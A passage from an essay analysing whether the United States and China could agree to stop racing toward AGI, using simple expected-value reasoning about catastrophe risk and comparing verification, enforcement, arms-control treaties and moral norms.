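This is negative when p is greater than W ÷ (W + D). If the government considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, it will prefer to stop once p exceeds 10%, provided it knows that the rival has stopped too. Such a government mainly needs a way to verify that the rival has stopped. If it thinks the rival is still racing, it may race as well, because the danger exists whether or not it races.

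A government that puts p at 1% would be tempted to cheat even on a rival that kept its word. It could still prefer a ban to the race. If both sides race with equal chances, each can expect

(1 − p)(W − L) ÷ 2 − pD

Two governments that barely believe in loss of control could still agree on a ban if each thinks its rival's victory would be at least as bad as its own would be good. They would need penalties as well as inspections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise distinguishes verification, which gives a state information about what others are doing, from enforcement, which makes defecting less attractive.

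The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the rivals have equal chances of winning. A government that is sure of winning has little to fear from its rival's success and no selfish reason to stop except loss of control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two countries avoid it with an agreement under which China mostly inspects the United States. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting this calmly, and a threat of war could just as well make the leading country hurry.

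The small gap between Chinese downloadable models and the best American ones makes mutual fear more plausible than it would be if one country were years ahead, while the American advantage in chips makes it less plausible. Such fear depends on whether leaders believe they could lose, and officials who boast about winning have an obvious reason not to admit that they do.

*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites agreements to fight cybercrime and protect the oceans as evidence that states with different world views cooperate out of self-interest. Those agreements don't require a great power to give up a possible military advantage, so Cold War arms control treaties are better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 without agreeing on much else, because each feared what the other might build.

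Moral condemnation is still useful where self-interest is not enough to secure compliance, because inspectors cannot watch every researcher. A norm can also survive shifts in the balance of power that lead states to abandon treaties. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after Russia had become much weaker and American leaders worried more about other countries' missiles.
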